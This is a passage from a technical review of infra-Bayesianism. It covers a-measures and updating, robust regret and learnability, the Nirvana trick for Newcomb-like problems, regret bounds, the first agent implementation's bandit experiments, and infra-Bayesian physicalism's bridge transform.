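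In advance, planning to bet has an expected reward of 0.9 + 0.1 = 1 under measure 1. Under measure 2 the bet pays nothing, but B is likely, so the expected reward is 0.9. Planning to play safe has an expected reward of 0.55 under measure 1 and 0.95 under measure 2. The worst-case expected reward is therefore 0.9 for betting and only 0.55 for playing safe.

Now the agent observes A. If it updates in the obvious way, by conditioning each measure separately with Bayes' rule, the bet guarantees 0 and the safe choice guarantees 0.5. The agent therefore abandons its plan, even though the plan already allowed for everything it has learned.

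This update has two flaws. First, it treats the measures equally, although measure 1 gave A nine times the probability that measure 2 did. We could correct this by multiplying each measure's rewards by the probability it gave to A, but the bet would still guarantee only 0, while the safe choice would guarantee 0.05. Second, the update ignores that under measure 2 the agent would probably have observed B and received 1. To correct this, we also add each measure's expected reward from B, which is 0.1 for measure 1 and 0.9 for measure 2.

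| Guaranteed reward | Bet | Safe choice |
|---|---|---|
| In advance | 0.90 | 0.55 |
| After A, conditioning each measure separately | 0 | 0.50 |
| After A, with scales only | 0 | 0.05 |
| After A, with scales and offsets | 0.90 | 0.55 |

The general theory builds these two numbers into the agent's beliefs. An a-measure (short for affine measure) is a pair $(\lambda\mu,b)$, where $\mu$ is a probability measure, $\lambda\ge0$ is a scale and $b\ge0$ is an offset. It gives a reward $f$ the value $\lambda E_\mu[f]+b$. An infradistribution is a set of a-measures that meets some technical conditions, and its lower expectation is

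$$\underline{E}_\Psi[f]=\inf_{(\lambda\mu,b)\in\Psi}\bigl(\lambda E_\mu[f]+b\bigr).$$

A credal set is the special case in which every scale is 1 and every offset is 0. When the agent observes an event $A$, each a-measure changes as follows:

$$(\lambda\mu,\;b)\;\mapsto\;\bigl(\lambda\,\mu(A)\,\mu_A,\;\;b+\lambda E_\mu[g\,\mathbf 1_{\text{not }A}]\bigr).$$

Here $\mu_A$ is $\mu$ conditioned on $A$, and $g$ is the reward from the agent's policy. The term $\mathbf 1_{\text{not }A}$ is 1 if $A$ does not happen and 0 otherwise, so the offset grows by the expected reward under $\mu$ from the outcomes that are now ruled out.

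The agent then rescales the whole set so that a certain reward of 0 has value 0 and a certain reward of 1 has value 1. In the example, this means subtracting 0.1 from every value and dividing the result by 0.9. The bet is then worth about 0.89 and the safe choice 0.5, so the bet still ranks higher. If there is only one a-measure, the procedure reduces to Bayes' rule.

To maintain this consistency, an agent can't update on evidence without knowing its goals and its plans for events that did not happen. If B gave a reward of 0 instead of 1, both offsets would be 0, and the agent should play safe after A. Two agents with the same prior and evidence can therefore end up with different beliefs if their rewards differ.

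Some readers asked why an agent that has observed A should care what it would have received after B. Kosoy answered that one could equally ask why a Bayesian should stick to an earlier prior. Both rules keep updating from undoing the agent's original plan, which was the best one by its own standards. This matters for learning because regret also measures an agent's performance from the start.

A credal set is a claim about the world, and it is true if it contains the true distribution. With offsets, it is less clear what would make a set of a-measures true, since the set can also represent an agent's dislike of risk. Kosoy answers that a credal set guarantees a certain reward if the true distribution is in the set and nothing otherwise, whereas the reward guaranteed by a general infradistribution can vary with the true distribution.

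### Robust regret and learnability

An agent's actions affect what it observes, so its hypotheses must specify what could follow from each policy. A law $\Lambda$ assigns to every policy $\pi$ a credal set $\Lambda(\pi)$ of distributions over complete histories. We can imagine that an opponent, whom Kosoy and Appel call Murphy, knows the agent's policy and picks the distribution in $\Lambda(\pi)$ that is worst for the agent.

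The best reward that any policy can guarantee under a law is the robust benchmark. A policy's robust regret is the benchmark minus the reward that the policy itself guarantees:

$$\text{Regret}_\Lambda(\pi)=\max_{\pi'}\min_{\mu\in\Lambda(\pi')}E_\mu[r]\;-\;\min_{\mu\in\Lambda(\pi)}E_\mu[r],$$

where $r$ is the average reward over the agent's lifetime.

Suppose a law says that a left lever pays 1 with a probability between 0.4 and 0.6, which may change every round, and that a right lever pays 1 with probability exactly 0.5. Always pulling right achieves the benchmark of 0.5 a round, so this policy has no robust regret even if the left lever pays 60% of the time. But if the agent also considers the law "the left lever pays 60% of the time", which has a benchmark of 0.6, it must find out whether the left lever is better in order to have low regret under both laws. The guarantees are therefore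 only as strong as the most informative true law that the agent considers.

A class of laws is learnable if an agent can achieve low regret under all of them without knowing in advance which is true. More exactly, suppose each reward counts $\gamma$ times as much as the one before. The class is learnable if we can choose one policy for each $\gamma$ so that the regret under every law in the class tends to zero as $\gamma$ approaches 1. As $\gamma$ grows, the agent gives more weight to later rewards, so the reward it loses during a given amount of exploration matters relatively less.

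*Performance guarantees* proves that laws about levers like these are always learnable. The agent pulls the lever with the best average so far and keeps trying the others, but less and less often. Suppose the true law guarantees 0.5 from the right lever. Murphy may make the left lever give high rewards for a while to lure the agent, but in the long run the right lever's average can't fall below 0.5. The agent stays with the left lever only while that lever's average is higher, so it gets at least about 0.5 either way.

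Other classes are not learnable. For example, no policy can do well both in a world where the left of two identical doors is a trap and in a world where the right one is. Each of these worlds is also a law, so infra-Bayesianism has the same problem with traps as the ordinary theory.

An agent can learn any learnable countable class of laws by giving each law a positive weight and maximising the weighted sum of guaranteed rewards. Researchers have also proved upper bounds on regret for several classes. According to the announcement *New Paper*, one algorithm that achieves such a bound forms its beliefs much as a logical inductor does and then acts on them.

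### Worlds that respond to the agent's policy

In Newcomb's problem, one box always contains \$1,000, and a second, closed box contains either \$1 million or nothing. The agent can take only the closed box or take both. A perfect predictor has put the million in the closed box if and only if it predicted that the agent would take only that box. An agent who takes only the closed box therefore gets \$1 million, and one who takes both gets \$1,000.

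This is hard to express as an ordinary hypothesis, which describes how the world responds to actions, because here the world responds to the agent's policy before the agent acts. Kosoy solves this by leaving the prediction open, as if the predictor could write down anything, and adding that the agent receives an infinite reward if the prediction is false. Kosoy and Appel call this the Nirvana trick.

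| | Predictor expects one box | Predictor expects both boxes | Guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent takes one box | \$1 million | infinite reward | \$1 million |
| Agent takes both boxes | infinite reward | \$1,000 | \$1,000 |

The agent assumes it would receive an infinite reward if a prediction were false, so a false prediction is never the worst case. It therefore plans as if every prediction will be correct, and takes one box. Its experience can never contradict the assumption about the reward, because the predictor never fails.

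If the agent could decide by tossing a coin, it would have some chance of proving any prediction false, and the infinite reward for doing so would make its expected reward infinite. Kosoy and Appel therefore allow only deterministic policies and treat any random device as part of the world. They also describe a milder version in which a false prediction leads to the maximum ordinary reward forever. This version covers fewer problems but fits better with learning theory.

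Brittany Gelb's sequence *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* gives the device a more natural meaning. In its part on predictors, *Formalizing Newcombian problems with fuzzy infra-Bayesianism*, each hidden state of the world records a predicted policy. As long as the agent acts as predicted, the world continues normally. If it acts differently, there is no next state, because the model treats a failed prediction as a logical contradiction.

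The probabilities of the possible outcomes can then add up to less than 1, and the missing part is the probability of a contradiction. Gelb's sequence uses losses between 0 and 1 instead of rewards, and the missing part adds no loss, which is equivalent to giving it the maximum reward of 1. A measure with total probability $\lambda$ therefore corresponds to an a-measure with scale $\lambda$ and offset $1-\lambda$. By contrast, the standard theory of AIXI treats missing probability as the agent receiving no further reward.

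A commenter on *Infra-Bayesianism Distillation* objected that infra-Bayesianism is just evidential decision theory. An evidential decision theorist takes the action that would be the best news, which in Newcomb's problem is taking one box. Someone replied that the two theories do agree on Newcomb's problem but differ in other cases.

One such case is the coin problem that defeats an agent built on a logical inductor. The agent chooses between \$5 and \$10 after seeing the coin, and heads brings an extra \$100 if the predictor forecast that it would take the \$5 on tails. Once the agent has seen tails, taking the \$5 gives it no evidence that it will win the \$100. But an infra-Bayesian agent compares complete policies. If it plans to take the \$5 on tails and the \$10 on heads, a correct forecast gives it an average of \$57.50. A false forecast would cost it the \$100 on heads, but on tails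 its action would contradict the forecast. If that contradiction counts as \$110, the most anyone can win, the average is \$60. The plan therefore guarantees an average of at least \$57.50, whereas always taking the \$10 guarantees only \$10. After the coin lands tails, the offset preserves the value of the heads branch, so the agent keeps to its plan.

*Formalizing Newcombian problems* also covers a blackmail case. A house has a 1% chance of termites that would cause \$1 million of damage. A truthful blackmailer who can predict the owner's choice sends a letter only if there are no termites and the owner will pay \$1,000, or if there are termites and the owner will not pay. An evidential decision theorist who gets the letter pays, because paying is evidence that there are no termites. This policy costs \$10,990 on average, since the blackmailer sends the letter whenever the house has no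 termites. The infra-Bayesian agent refuses to pay, which costs \$10,000 on average.

The method fails when the outcome depends on what the agent would do in a situation that never arises. Suppose both of Newcomb's boxes are transparent, and the predictor fills the second box only if it expects the agent to take that box alone on seeing it full. Even if the agent plans to do that, the predictor may wrongly expect it to take both. The second box is then empty, so the agent never sees it full and never contradicts the prediction. Without a contradiction, the method can't rule this case out, and the agent can guarantee only the \$1,000 in the first box, whatever it would do if the second were full.

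Problems without this feature satisfy a condition called pseudocausality. For those problems, the policies that do best against the model also do best against the real predictor as $\gamma$ approaches 1. A problem that violates the condition could be called unfair, since it punishes the agent for something it would do only in a situation with probability zero. Kosoy told Filan that this answer may be good enough but was not sure.

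A little noise also solves the problem if the game repeats. Suppose the predictor fills the box 1% of the time even when it expects the agent to take both. An agent that takes only the full box whenever it sees one will eventually prove that prediction wrong. If the predictor keeps expecting the agent to take both, the chance that the box stays empty for 500 rounds is $0.99^{500}$, or about 0.7%. Over enough rounds, taking only the full box becomes the best policy.

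### An infra-Bayesian analogue of AIXI

AIXI averages over environments and gives more weight to those with short programs. An infra-Bayesian analogue would average over laws and give more weight to those with short descriptions. If $\phi$ is a description of length $\ell(\phi)$ and $\Lambda_\phi$ is the law it describes, the rule would be roughly

$$\pi^*=\arg\max_\pi\sum_\phi 2^{-\ell(\phi)}\min_{\mu\in\Lambda_\phi(\pi)}E_\mu[r].$$

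Such a rule needs a language for laws, and infra-Bayesian logic is one proposal. We combine two hypotheses with "and" by taking the distributions that belong to both credal sets, and with "or" by taking both sets and adding the mixtures needed to make the result convex.

These operations don't obey all the usual rules of logic. For example, the hypothesis that a coin "always lands heads or always lands tails" includes every mixture of the two, so it includes a fair coin. "Fair and (always heads or always tails)" is therefore possible, even though "fair and always heads" and "fair and always tails" are both contradictions.

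In the sketch of this analogue, the language has a symbol for the world's initial state and a symbol for each action, which describes the states the action could lead to. Sentences in the language describe laws with hidden states, and the prior gives longer sentences less weight. The goal is a bounded version of AIXI, whose hypotheses an agent with limited computing power could use. Kosoy hoped that reasoning in this logic might be easier than in classical logic under some assumptions, but had not proved this at the time of the interview.

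Kosoy argues for this prior over Solomonoff's, starting from the usual defence of Solomonoff induction, that we live in a simple universe. A universe that a short program can generate can't contain a Solomonoff predictor, because no computer can run one. It could contain a time-limited version, but that version's hypotheses would include the true universe only if the universe were easy to compute as well as simple, and it isn't. The infra-Bayesian prior needs only the weaker assumption that the universe has some simple, easily computed properties that an agent can exploit.

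The infra-Bayesian analogue of AIXI would still depend on an arbitrary choice of language, much as AIXI depends on its universal machine. Leike and Hutter's dogmatic environment, which gives no reward after the agent first departs from a chosen policy, is also a law. If this law had a short enough description in the language, the infra-Bayesian agent would follow the policy just as AIXI does.

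## How strong are infra-Bayesian guarantees?

Unlike logical inductors, infra-Bayesian agents have performance guarantees that apply after a finite number of rounds. In several kinds of problem, robust regret grows no faster than roughly the square root of the number of rounds. But the agent is guaranteed only as much reward as some true law guarantees, which may be very little. The theorems also don't cover environments with traps, and the first working agent has been tested only on very small problems.

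### Bandits with an unpredictable part

In a bandit problem, an agent repeatedly picks one of several options, called arms, and each round starts afresh. In the stochastic version, each arm has a fixed average reward. In the adversarial version, the rewards can change arbitrarily from round to round. If there are infinitely many arms, though, the theory still requires each round's reward to vary with the arm in some regular way.

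*Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) drops both assumptions. Each arm has a credal set of outcome distributions, and in every round an opponent sees the agent's choice and picks a distribution from that arm's set. The agent knows a list of hypotheses about which credal set belongs to which arm, but not which hypothesis is true.

For example, suppose a city sets its traffic lights every morning. Residents of one neighbourhood make a constant average number of leisure trips, but they split these trips unpredictably between the beach and the cinema, perhaps in response to the lights. If the lights delay beach drivers by 20 seconds on average and cinema drivers by 5, the worst case is that everyone goes to the beach and waits an average of 20 seconds. A setting that delays both groups by 11 seconds has a better worst case. But longer green lights for these drivers mean longer red lights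 for traffic on the road that crosses both routes, so the city must also learn how many people use each part of the network.

Kosoy's algorithm is optimistic. It considers the hypotheses that fit the data so far, finds the one that guarantees the most reward, and plays the best arm under that hypothesis. If the reward is as high as the hypothesis promised, the agent has lost nothing. Otherwise, the outcomes rule out that hypothesis and others like it. After $N$ rounds, ignoring logarithmic factors and a smaller term, the regret is at most about

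$$\frac{R\,D_Z^{2}\,D_W^{5/6}}{S}\,\sqrt N.$$

$D_Z$ is the dimension of the hypothesis space, and $D_W$ is the number of equations that each hypothesis imposes on the average outcome. $R$ is large if those equations are badly scaled. $S$ is small if the averages that a hypothesis allows barely touch the set of possible outcomes. Kosoy proved that any bound of this kind must depend on $D_Z$, $R$ and $S$.

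When regret grows with the square root of the number of rounds, playing a hundred times as many rounds makes the average regret per round ten times smaller. Regret grows only logarithmically if the best arm's guaranteed reward always exceeds, by a fixed margin, the highest reward any worse arm could give.

These results require hypotheses stated as equations, such as "residents make 10,000 leisure trips a day on average". Inequalities, such as "at least 10,000", can make learning much slower. Kosoy describes a family of hypotheses that approaches a set of inequalities in $D$ dimensions and proves that regret for this family grows at least as fast as $N^{(D-3)/(D-1)}$. The exponent is 0.5 for $D=5$ and 0.9 for $D=21$.

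### What the general bounds depend on

*Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) covers any problem in which an agent repeatedly chooses an action and observes an outcome. The outcome can be a whole episode of many steps, so the theory includes some forms of reinforcement learning.

Their bounds depend on a version of the decision-estimation coefficient. This measures how much reward an agent may miss when it has to choose between earning reward and testing hypotheses. It is the value of

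$$\min_p\max_\mu\;E\bigl[V_M-\hat r(a)\bigr]\quad\text{subject to}\quad E\bigl[d^2(a,M)\bigr]\le\varepsilon^2,$$

where the agent draws its action $a$ with probabilities $p$, and $\mu$ spreads a total weight of at most 1 over the hypotheses $M$. $V_M$ is the most reward that an action can guarantee under $M$, and $\hat r(a)$ is the reward the agent currently expects from $a$. The distance $d$ is between the agent's prediction for $a$ and the nearest distribution that $M$ allows. The constraint limits the weight on hypotheses that the agent's actions would quickly test.

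Suppose each of two levers pays either 0 or 1. The agent expects an average of 0.5 from the left lever and 0.3 from the right. One hypothesis is that the left lever pays at least 0.5 on average, and another is that the right lever pays at least 0.9. If the agent always pulls left, it never tests the second hypothesis. If it pulls right with probability $p$, it expects to lose $0.2p$ compared with always pulling left. The squared distance between a 0.3 chance and a 0.9 chance is about 0.216, so the constraint limits the weight $w$ on the second hypothesis to $\varepsilon^2/(0.216\,p)$. The agent therefore minimises

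$$0.4\,w+0.2\,p,$$

where 0.4 is the extra reward that the second hypothesis promises. For $\varepsilon=0.1$, the best $p$ is about 0.3 and the value is about 0.12. For smaller $\varepsilon$ the value is about $1.2\,\varepsilon$.

This proportionality leads to the square root. Over $T$ rounds, regret is at most $2T$ times the coefficient at $\varepsilon=\sqrt{\beta/T}$, where $\beta$ is a limit on the total squared prediction error, plus terms for overestimated rewards and for the chance that the predictions fail. If the coefficient never exceeds $c\,\varepsilon$, whatever the agent currently predicts, the main term is at most $2c\sqrt{\beta T}$. For a finite list of $n$ hypotheses and a failure probability of $\delta$, Appel and Kosoy achieve $\beta=\ln(2n/\delta)$. With a million hypotheses and a failure probability of one in a thousand, $\beta$ is only about 21.

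The predictions come from a betting market, as in Kosoy's forecaster for incomplete models, but with an extra, pessimistic bettor who profits if the market's reward prediction is too high. Suppose a true law guarantees a reward of at least 0.7 from a lever that gives 0.8, and the market predicts 0.9. That prediction is consistent with the law, so only the pessimistic bettor can correct it.

If the coefficient shrinks more slowly than every power of $\varepsilon$, no algorithm can keep regret below any fixed power of $T$ smaller than 1. The upper and lower bounds on regret don't match. For example, if the coefficient shrinks as $\sqrt\varepsilon$, the upper bound grows as $T^{3/4}$ and the lower bound as $T^{1/2}$.

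Appel and Kosoy apply the theory to two cases:

- **Robust linear bandits.** They improve Kosoy's earlier bound by replacing $D_Z^2$ with $D_Z$, which makes it about 20 times smaller when the hypotheses have 20 dimensions.
- **Tabular reinforcement learning.** For episodes of $H$ steps with $S$ states and $A$ actions, regret over $T$ episodes is at most about $\sqrt{H^2S^3AT}$. The best earlier bound grew as $T^{2/3}$. Over a million episodes, $T^{2/3}$ is 10,000 and $\sqrt T$ is 1,000.

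*On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) gives an efficient algorithm that achieves the square-root rate in a special case of the linear problem. No algorithm can improve on this rate by more than logarithmic factors, because the problem includes ordinary linear bandits, which have the same limit.

The agent achieves these rates against a modest target, the reward that the true hypothesis guarantees. Kosoy and Pathak acknowledge that this is easier than matching the best hypothesis in hindsight. But the harder target can be unachievable, because in some robust reinforcement learning problems, regret against the best policy in hindsight must grow exponentially with episode length.

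### Applying a bound to a finite record

Suppose we know that a true law guarantees a reward of 0.5 a round, and a system has earned an average of 0.4 over 10,000 rounds, for a total shortfall of 1,000. If a known algorithm has expected regret of at most $3\sqrt T$ after $T$ rounds, its expected shortfall would be at most 300. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, luck typically changes the total by about 50 or less, so the system has performed worse than the algorithm guarantees. We couldn't draw such a conclusion from the logical induction criterion, because a system can satisfy it after any finite number of mistakes.

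However, the constants in the proven bounds can be enormous. In one of the simplest linear bandits, the arms are points on a circle, rewards lie between −1 and 1, and the average reward is a linear function of the arm's coordinates. With the settings Kosoy suggests, the explicit bound is still larger than the greatest possible regret after 100 million rounds. The algorithm may learn much faster than this, but a grader can't work out how much faster from the bound.

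### The first implementation

In 2026, Aryal and colleagues built the first infra-Bayesian reinforcement learning agent. It stores only the corner points of its set of a-measures, because the other points never determine the worst case. With a single a-measure, it behaved exactly like a Bayesian agent in four simple bandits.

In Aryal and colleagues' first test of Knightian uncertainty, arm 1 pays 1 with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and arm 2 pays 1 with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. Both probabilities can change every round. The infra-Bayesian agent always pulls arm 2, which guarantees an average payoff of at least 0.4. Its expected regret is at most 0.3 a round, when arm 1 pays 0.7 on average and arm 2 pays 0.4. A Bayesian agent that is certain arm 1 is better can have an expected regret of 0.5 a round, when arm 1 pays 0.3 on average and arm 2 pays 0.8. But the test compared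 the infra-Bayesian agent with agents certain of one extreme case, and Aryal and colleagues note that a Bayesian with a uniform prior would also choose arm 2.

The regret in this test grows linearly because Aryal and colleagues compare the agent with the best arm in the actual environment. This is consistent with the square-root theorems, which bound robust regret, the shortfall from the best reward any policy can guarantee. Always pulling arm 2 has no robust regret, because no policy can guarantee more than 0.4.

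A second experiment has a good arm that pays 1 with probability 0.7 and a poor arm that pays 1 with probability 0.3. The agent doesn't know which is which. In risky worlds, the good arm also has a small chance of costing 1,000. The Bayesian agents assign a probability to the world being risky, but the infra-Bayesian agent doesn't.

| Worlds | Agent | Median regret | Catastrophe rate |
|---|---|---|---|
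| 99% risky | Infra-Bayesian | 9.6 | 4% |
| 99% risky | Greedy Bayesian, expects 99% risky | 9.6 | 4% |
| 99% risky | Greedy Bayesian, expects 1% risky | 609.6 | 65% |
| 1% risky | Infra-Bayesian | 39.6 | 0% |
| 1% risky | Greedy Bayesian, expects 1% risky | 0.4 | 1.5% |

These figures are consistent with runs of 100 rounds in which the dangerous arm has a 1% chance of disaster per pull. Each pull of that arm then has an expected reward of 0.7 − 10 = −9.3, which is 9.6 below the poor arm's 0.3. The median infra-Bayesian run in risky worlds therefore includes one pull of the dangerous arm, while the misinformed Bayesian's includes more than 60. Thompson sampling, which explores by acting on hypotheses drawn at random from the agent's beliefs, barely helped the misinformed Bayesian, whose median regret with it was 595.2.

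In safe worlds, each pull of the poor arm adds 0.4 to regret, so a regret of 39.6 means that the infra-Bayesian agent pulled that arm in 99 rounds out of 100. The agent can't learn that the world is safe, because the poor arm behaves the same way in both kinds of world.

The Bayesian's failure also depends on how wrong its prior was. If the probability of a risky world is $q$, the good arm has an expected reward of $0.7-10q$, which is below 0.3 whenever $q$ is above 4%. A Bayesian that initially gave a risky world a 50% or even a 10% chance would therefore have been cautious too, once it knew which arm was which. Aryal and colleagues tested only priors of 1% and 99%.

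Their version of Newcomb's problem has smaller prizes. Taking one box pays 10 if the predictor expected that and 0 otherwise, while taking both pays 11 if the predictor expected one box and 1 otherwise. The predictor has accuracy $\alpha$. If the agent takes one box with probability $p$, the predictor expects one box with probability $p(2\alpha-1)+1-\alpha$. The agent's average reward is

$$10\,\bigl[p(2\alpha-1)+1-\alpha\bigr]+(1-p).$$

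Each unit of $p$ adds $10(2\alpha-1)-1=20\alpha-11$ to the expected reward, which is positive when $\alpha$ is above 0.55. The agent switched to taking one box at that accuracy. At exactly 0.55, every policy earns 5.5. This test confirms that the program compares policies correctly, but it involves no learning, since the agent knows the rewards and the predictor's accuracy from the start.

All these problems are stateless, meaning an action never changes the situation in later rounds. They also have few outcomes and hypotheses. Aryal and colleagues leave larger problems to future work.

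### Is the worst case too cautious?

The result in safe worlds supports a common objection to the maximin rule, that it makes agents too cautious. Kosoy replies, as in the meteor example, that the agent also averages over laws. In the experiment, we can give the law "the world is safe" a weight of $w$ and the law "the world may be safe or risky" the rest. Once the agent knows which arm is which, the good arm is worth $0.7w-9.3(1-w)$, and the agent pulls it if $w$ is above 96%. The second law must therefore have a weight below 4%, which is the same threshold that the Bayesian faces. So the agent avoids excessive caution only if its designer makes the kind of judgement about probability that the worst-case rule was meant to make unnecessary.

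Another possible remedy is to average over the members of each credal set. In the 2022 AXRP podcast interview *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*, Kosoy replied that averaging turns the agent back into a Bayesian, with guarantees only for environments that match its prior.

### Low regret under weak laws

A law that guarantees little reward is easy to satisfy. Suppose an agent gets 1 for a sunny day and 0 for a rainy day, and loses 0.1 whenever it touches a hot stove. It knows that the stove always burns but has no law about the weather. The worst case is endless rain, so the best possible guarantee is 0. An agent that touches the stove after every sunny day has the same guarantee, because in endless rain it never touches the stove. It therefore has no robust regret, even though it burns itself every day in a sunny climate.

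A critic uses the hot stove example in *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* to argue that the theory's general guarantees are still "pretty weak". The agent has learned that the stove burns, but if it has unexplained good luck, it is no longer guaranteed to act on this knowledge.

More informative laws can help without describing the weather completely. Suppose it is sunny on exactly the days whose number is divisible by 4, 9, 25 or another square larger than 1. About 61% of days are then rainy. The agent has no hypothesis with this exact pattern, but it considers the law that days divisible by 4 or 9 are sunny. That law allows rain on two-thirds of days, so it guarantees a reward of about 0.333 a day. An agent that touched the stove every day in this weather would earn only 0.392 − 0.1 = 0.292, so low regret under the law rules out this behaviour. But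 if a burn reduced reward by only 0.05, the agent would earn 0.342, and the behaviour would no longer be ruled out. Low regret under a law rules out a mistake here only if the mistake loses more reward than the agent gets from sunny days that the law doesn't predict.

One proposed solution is to add laws such as "the rest of the world is worth at least 0.3 a day on average", but it is hard to choose the period for the average. Ever longer runs of good and bad weather would violate any such law with a fixed period. An average over the agent's whole life would make the law depend on how far ahead the agent looks, which can make learning impossible. For example, to test a law that the stove turns things to gold after burning the agent for half its life, the agent would have to spend half its life touching the stove.

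Kosoy replied that an agent has to explore, and that early chemists may also have looked foolish. A natural learning algorithm would touch the stove only if some plausible hypothesis made that worthwhile. The critic answered that the agent had already learned that the stove burns. Kosoy agreed that a regret bound doesn't exclude this behaviour and suggested a stricter criterion, under which the agent's policy must approach one that remains optimal when the world contains a little noise. But Kosoy then found that this criterion is flawed, because two laws can both be true without sharing an optimal policy.

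The critic, who also published a mostly critical review of infra-Bayesianism in February 2023, doubts that realistic agents could hold laws detailed enough to solve the problem. In partial defence of infra-Bayesianism, each additional true law can raise the guarantee, even if no law describes the whole world.

### Traps

The dangerous arm in Aryal and colleagues' experiment isn't strictly a trap, because the agent can pull the other arm after a disaster. The regret bounds apply only to problems without real traps, since each round of a bandit starts afresh, as does each episode in Appel and Kosoy's reinforcement learning problem. Kosoy has also proved that an agent can learn laws with finitely many hidden states, provided it can always get from any state to any other, whatever Murphy does, which rules out problems where the agent can die.

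Treating traps as Knightian uncertainty doesn't produce a useful guarantee either. If a single law doesn't specify which of two identical doors is the trap, both doors have a worst-case payoff of zero, so an agent that must pick one without randomising has no regret whichever it chooses.

### The choice of prior

An infra-Bayesian agent with a bad prior can repeatedly make the same mistake even if none of its hypotheses contains a trap. *Performance guarantees* gives an example in which the agent's observations spell out a message in Morse code, promising a large reward if the agent keeps taking an action that lowers its reward until a certain day. When the day arrives without the large reward, a new message names a later day. The agent keeps complying if its prior assigns a fairly high probability to the messages being true and a very low one to every other explanation of the code. A Bayesian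 agent can fail in the same way. A prior that favours simple laws might prevent this, since a law that rewards the agent for doing the opposite is about as simple as one that makes the messages true, but nobody has proved this.

Kosoy considers it natural to assume that there is a prior that is both rich and practical to use. A time-limited version of Solomonoff's prior comes close, and the success of deep learning suggests that simple algorithms can work in many domains.

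The prior also affects how soon a guarantee becomes useful. Suppose an agent minimises the weighted sum of its regrets under all laws, where each regret is between 0 and 1. If the sum is $\varepsilon$, the agent's regret under a law with weight $w$ can be as high as $\varepsilon/w$. A law with a 20-bit description has a weight of about one in a million, so the sum must fall below a millionth before it limits the agent's regret under that law.

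Appel and Kosoy's algorithm avoids this problem for a finite list of laws. It can give every law the same initial weight, and the bound on its prediction error grows only with the logarithm of the number of laws. Someone still has to choose the laws, and a true law missing from the list adds nothing to the guarantee.

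## Does infra-Bayesian physicalism place the agent inside its world?

Infra-Bayesian physicalism treats the agent's computer as an ordinary physical object, but it doesn't fully remove dualism. *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (Kosoy and Appel, 2021) proposed an agent that describes the whole world from the outside and then looks for places where its own program is running. It needs no special channels for actions and percepts. It still chooses only among the possible outputs of its program and has to trust its memory. In the original version, it also can't prefer that a computation not run.

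### The cost of a subjective viewpoint

AIXI's hypotheses predict percepts, such as the pixels in a robot's camera, but the laws of physics describe only particles and fields. AIXI therefore has to add a bridge rule, which locates the agent in the physical world and translates physical states into percepts. Kosoy and Appel think the bridge rule probably takes more bits to describe than the laws do. If so, the simplicity of physics is a poor reason to use a prior that favours short descriptions of percepts.

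Bridge rules also make strange hypotheses look plausible. In an example Kosoy gave Filan, someone throws a towel over an AI's camera and every pixel goes black. The hypothesis "when all the pixels are black, a constant of nature changes" takes only a few extra bits for AIXI, because it is easy to state in terms of percepts. A statement of it in terms of physics would be very long, because a camera is a complicated object with no special role in the laws of physics.

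A defender of AIXI can appeal to Solomonoff's error bound, which implies that even a thousand-bit bridge rule leads to only a limited number of prediction errors. Kosoy and Appel reply that learning to act can take far longer than learning to predict. For example, an agent that must guess a 20-bit password may need a million attempts. A single prediction error can also be disastrous if it comes at the wrong moment.

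### Beliefs about computations and physics

A physicalist hypothesis covers two kinds of facts. The set $\Phi$ contains the possible histories of the physical world, and each hypothesis can describe them in its own terms, such as tennis balls, atoms or quantum fields. The set $\Gamma$ contains tables, each of which lists an output for every program the agent might care about. One table gives 63 as the output of "7 × 9" and another gives 42. Only one table is correct, but the agent can't run every program, so it considers many tables.

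The hypothesis $\Theta$ is a set of contributions on $\Gamma\times\Phi$. A contribution is like a probability distribution, except that its total may be less than 1. The agent judges each policy by its highest expected loss in the set, which is the infra-Bayesian worst-case rule written with losses instead of rewards. Because the belief is joint, it can link the two kinds of facts, for example by specifying that the number on a calculator's screen is the output of the program the calculator was given.

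### The bridge transform

The bridge transform uses these links to determine which programs the world is running. Roughly, the world runs a program if a different output from that program would mean a different physical history.

The transform adds a third item to each possibility, making a triple $(y,\alpha,x)$. Here $y$ is the correct table of outputs, $x$ is the physical history, and $\alpha$ is the set of tables that the physical history leaves open. If every table in $\alpha$ gives the same output for a program, the world is running that program. A contribution $\theta$ on these triples belongs to the transform $\mathrm{Br}(\Theta)$ if it meets two conditions:

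1. Every triple with positive probability has $y\in\alpha$, so the correct table is among those left open.
2. For every function $s$ from tables to tables,

$$\mathrm{pr}_{\Gamma\times\Phi}\;\chi_{y\in\alpha}\;(s\times\mathrm{id})_*\,\theta\;\in\;\Theta.$$

The second condition is easiest to read from the right. The function $s$ replaces the table $y$ in each triple with $s(y)$ and leaves $\alpha$ and $x$ alone. The symbol $\chi_{y\in\alpha}$ deletes any triple whose new table isn't in $\alpha$, and $\mathrm{pr}$ drops $\alpha$ from the rest. The agent must already have considered the result possible. So if the physical history allows a table, swapping that table in must not contradict $\Theta$.

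### One program and one screen

Suppose there is only one program. It outputs 0 or 1, and the agent has no idea which. In one world, a screen displays the output. In another, the screen is always blank. The table shows tests of possible triples for the case where the output is 0.

| World | $\alpha$ | Result of swapping 0 for 1 | Allowed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screen shows 0 | {0, 1} | Output 1, screen shows 0 | No |
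| Screen shows 0 | {0} | Deleted, since 1 is not in $\alpha$ | Yes |
| Screen is blank | {0, 1} | Output 1, screen is blank | Yes |
| Screen is blank | {0} | Deleted, since 1 is not in $\alpha$ | Yes |

If the screen displays the output, $\alpha$ must be {0}, so the world is running the program. If the screen is blank, $\alpha$ may be {0, 1}, so the program may not be running. But the last row means it may also be running unseen.

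Records can also be unreliable. Suppose a lamp lights with probability 0.9 if the output is 1 and 0.2 if the output is 0. Kosoy and Appel prove that the highest possible probability that the program isn't running is the overlap between the two distributions. Here the overlap is 0.2 for a lit lamp plus 0.1 for an unlit one, or 0.3. The lamp behaves as if it copied the output 70% of the time and ignored it the other 30%.

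The method requires Knightian uncertainty about the output. Suppose the agent gives each output a probability of exactly 50%. A function $s$ that changes every output to 1 would give the output 1 a probability of 100%, which contradicts the agent's belief. The transform would then count the program as running even if the screen is blank. It also always counts a program as running if the agent is already certain of its output, as with "2 + 2".

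Whether the world runs a program therefore seems to depend on what the agent knows. Kosoy and Appel suggest this may be less subjective than it looks, because an agent's knowledge is recorded in the physical world, but they leave the question open.

### How the agent finds itself

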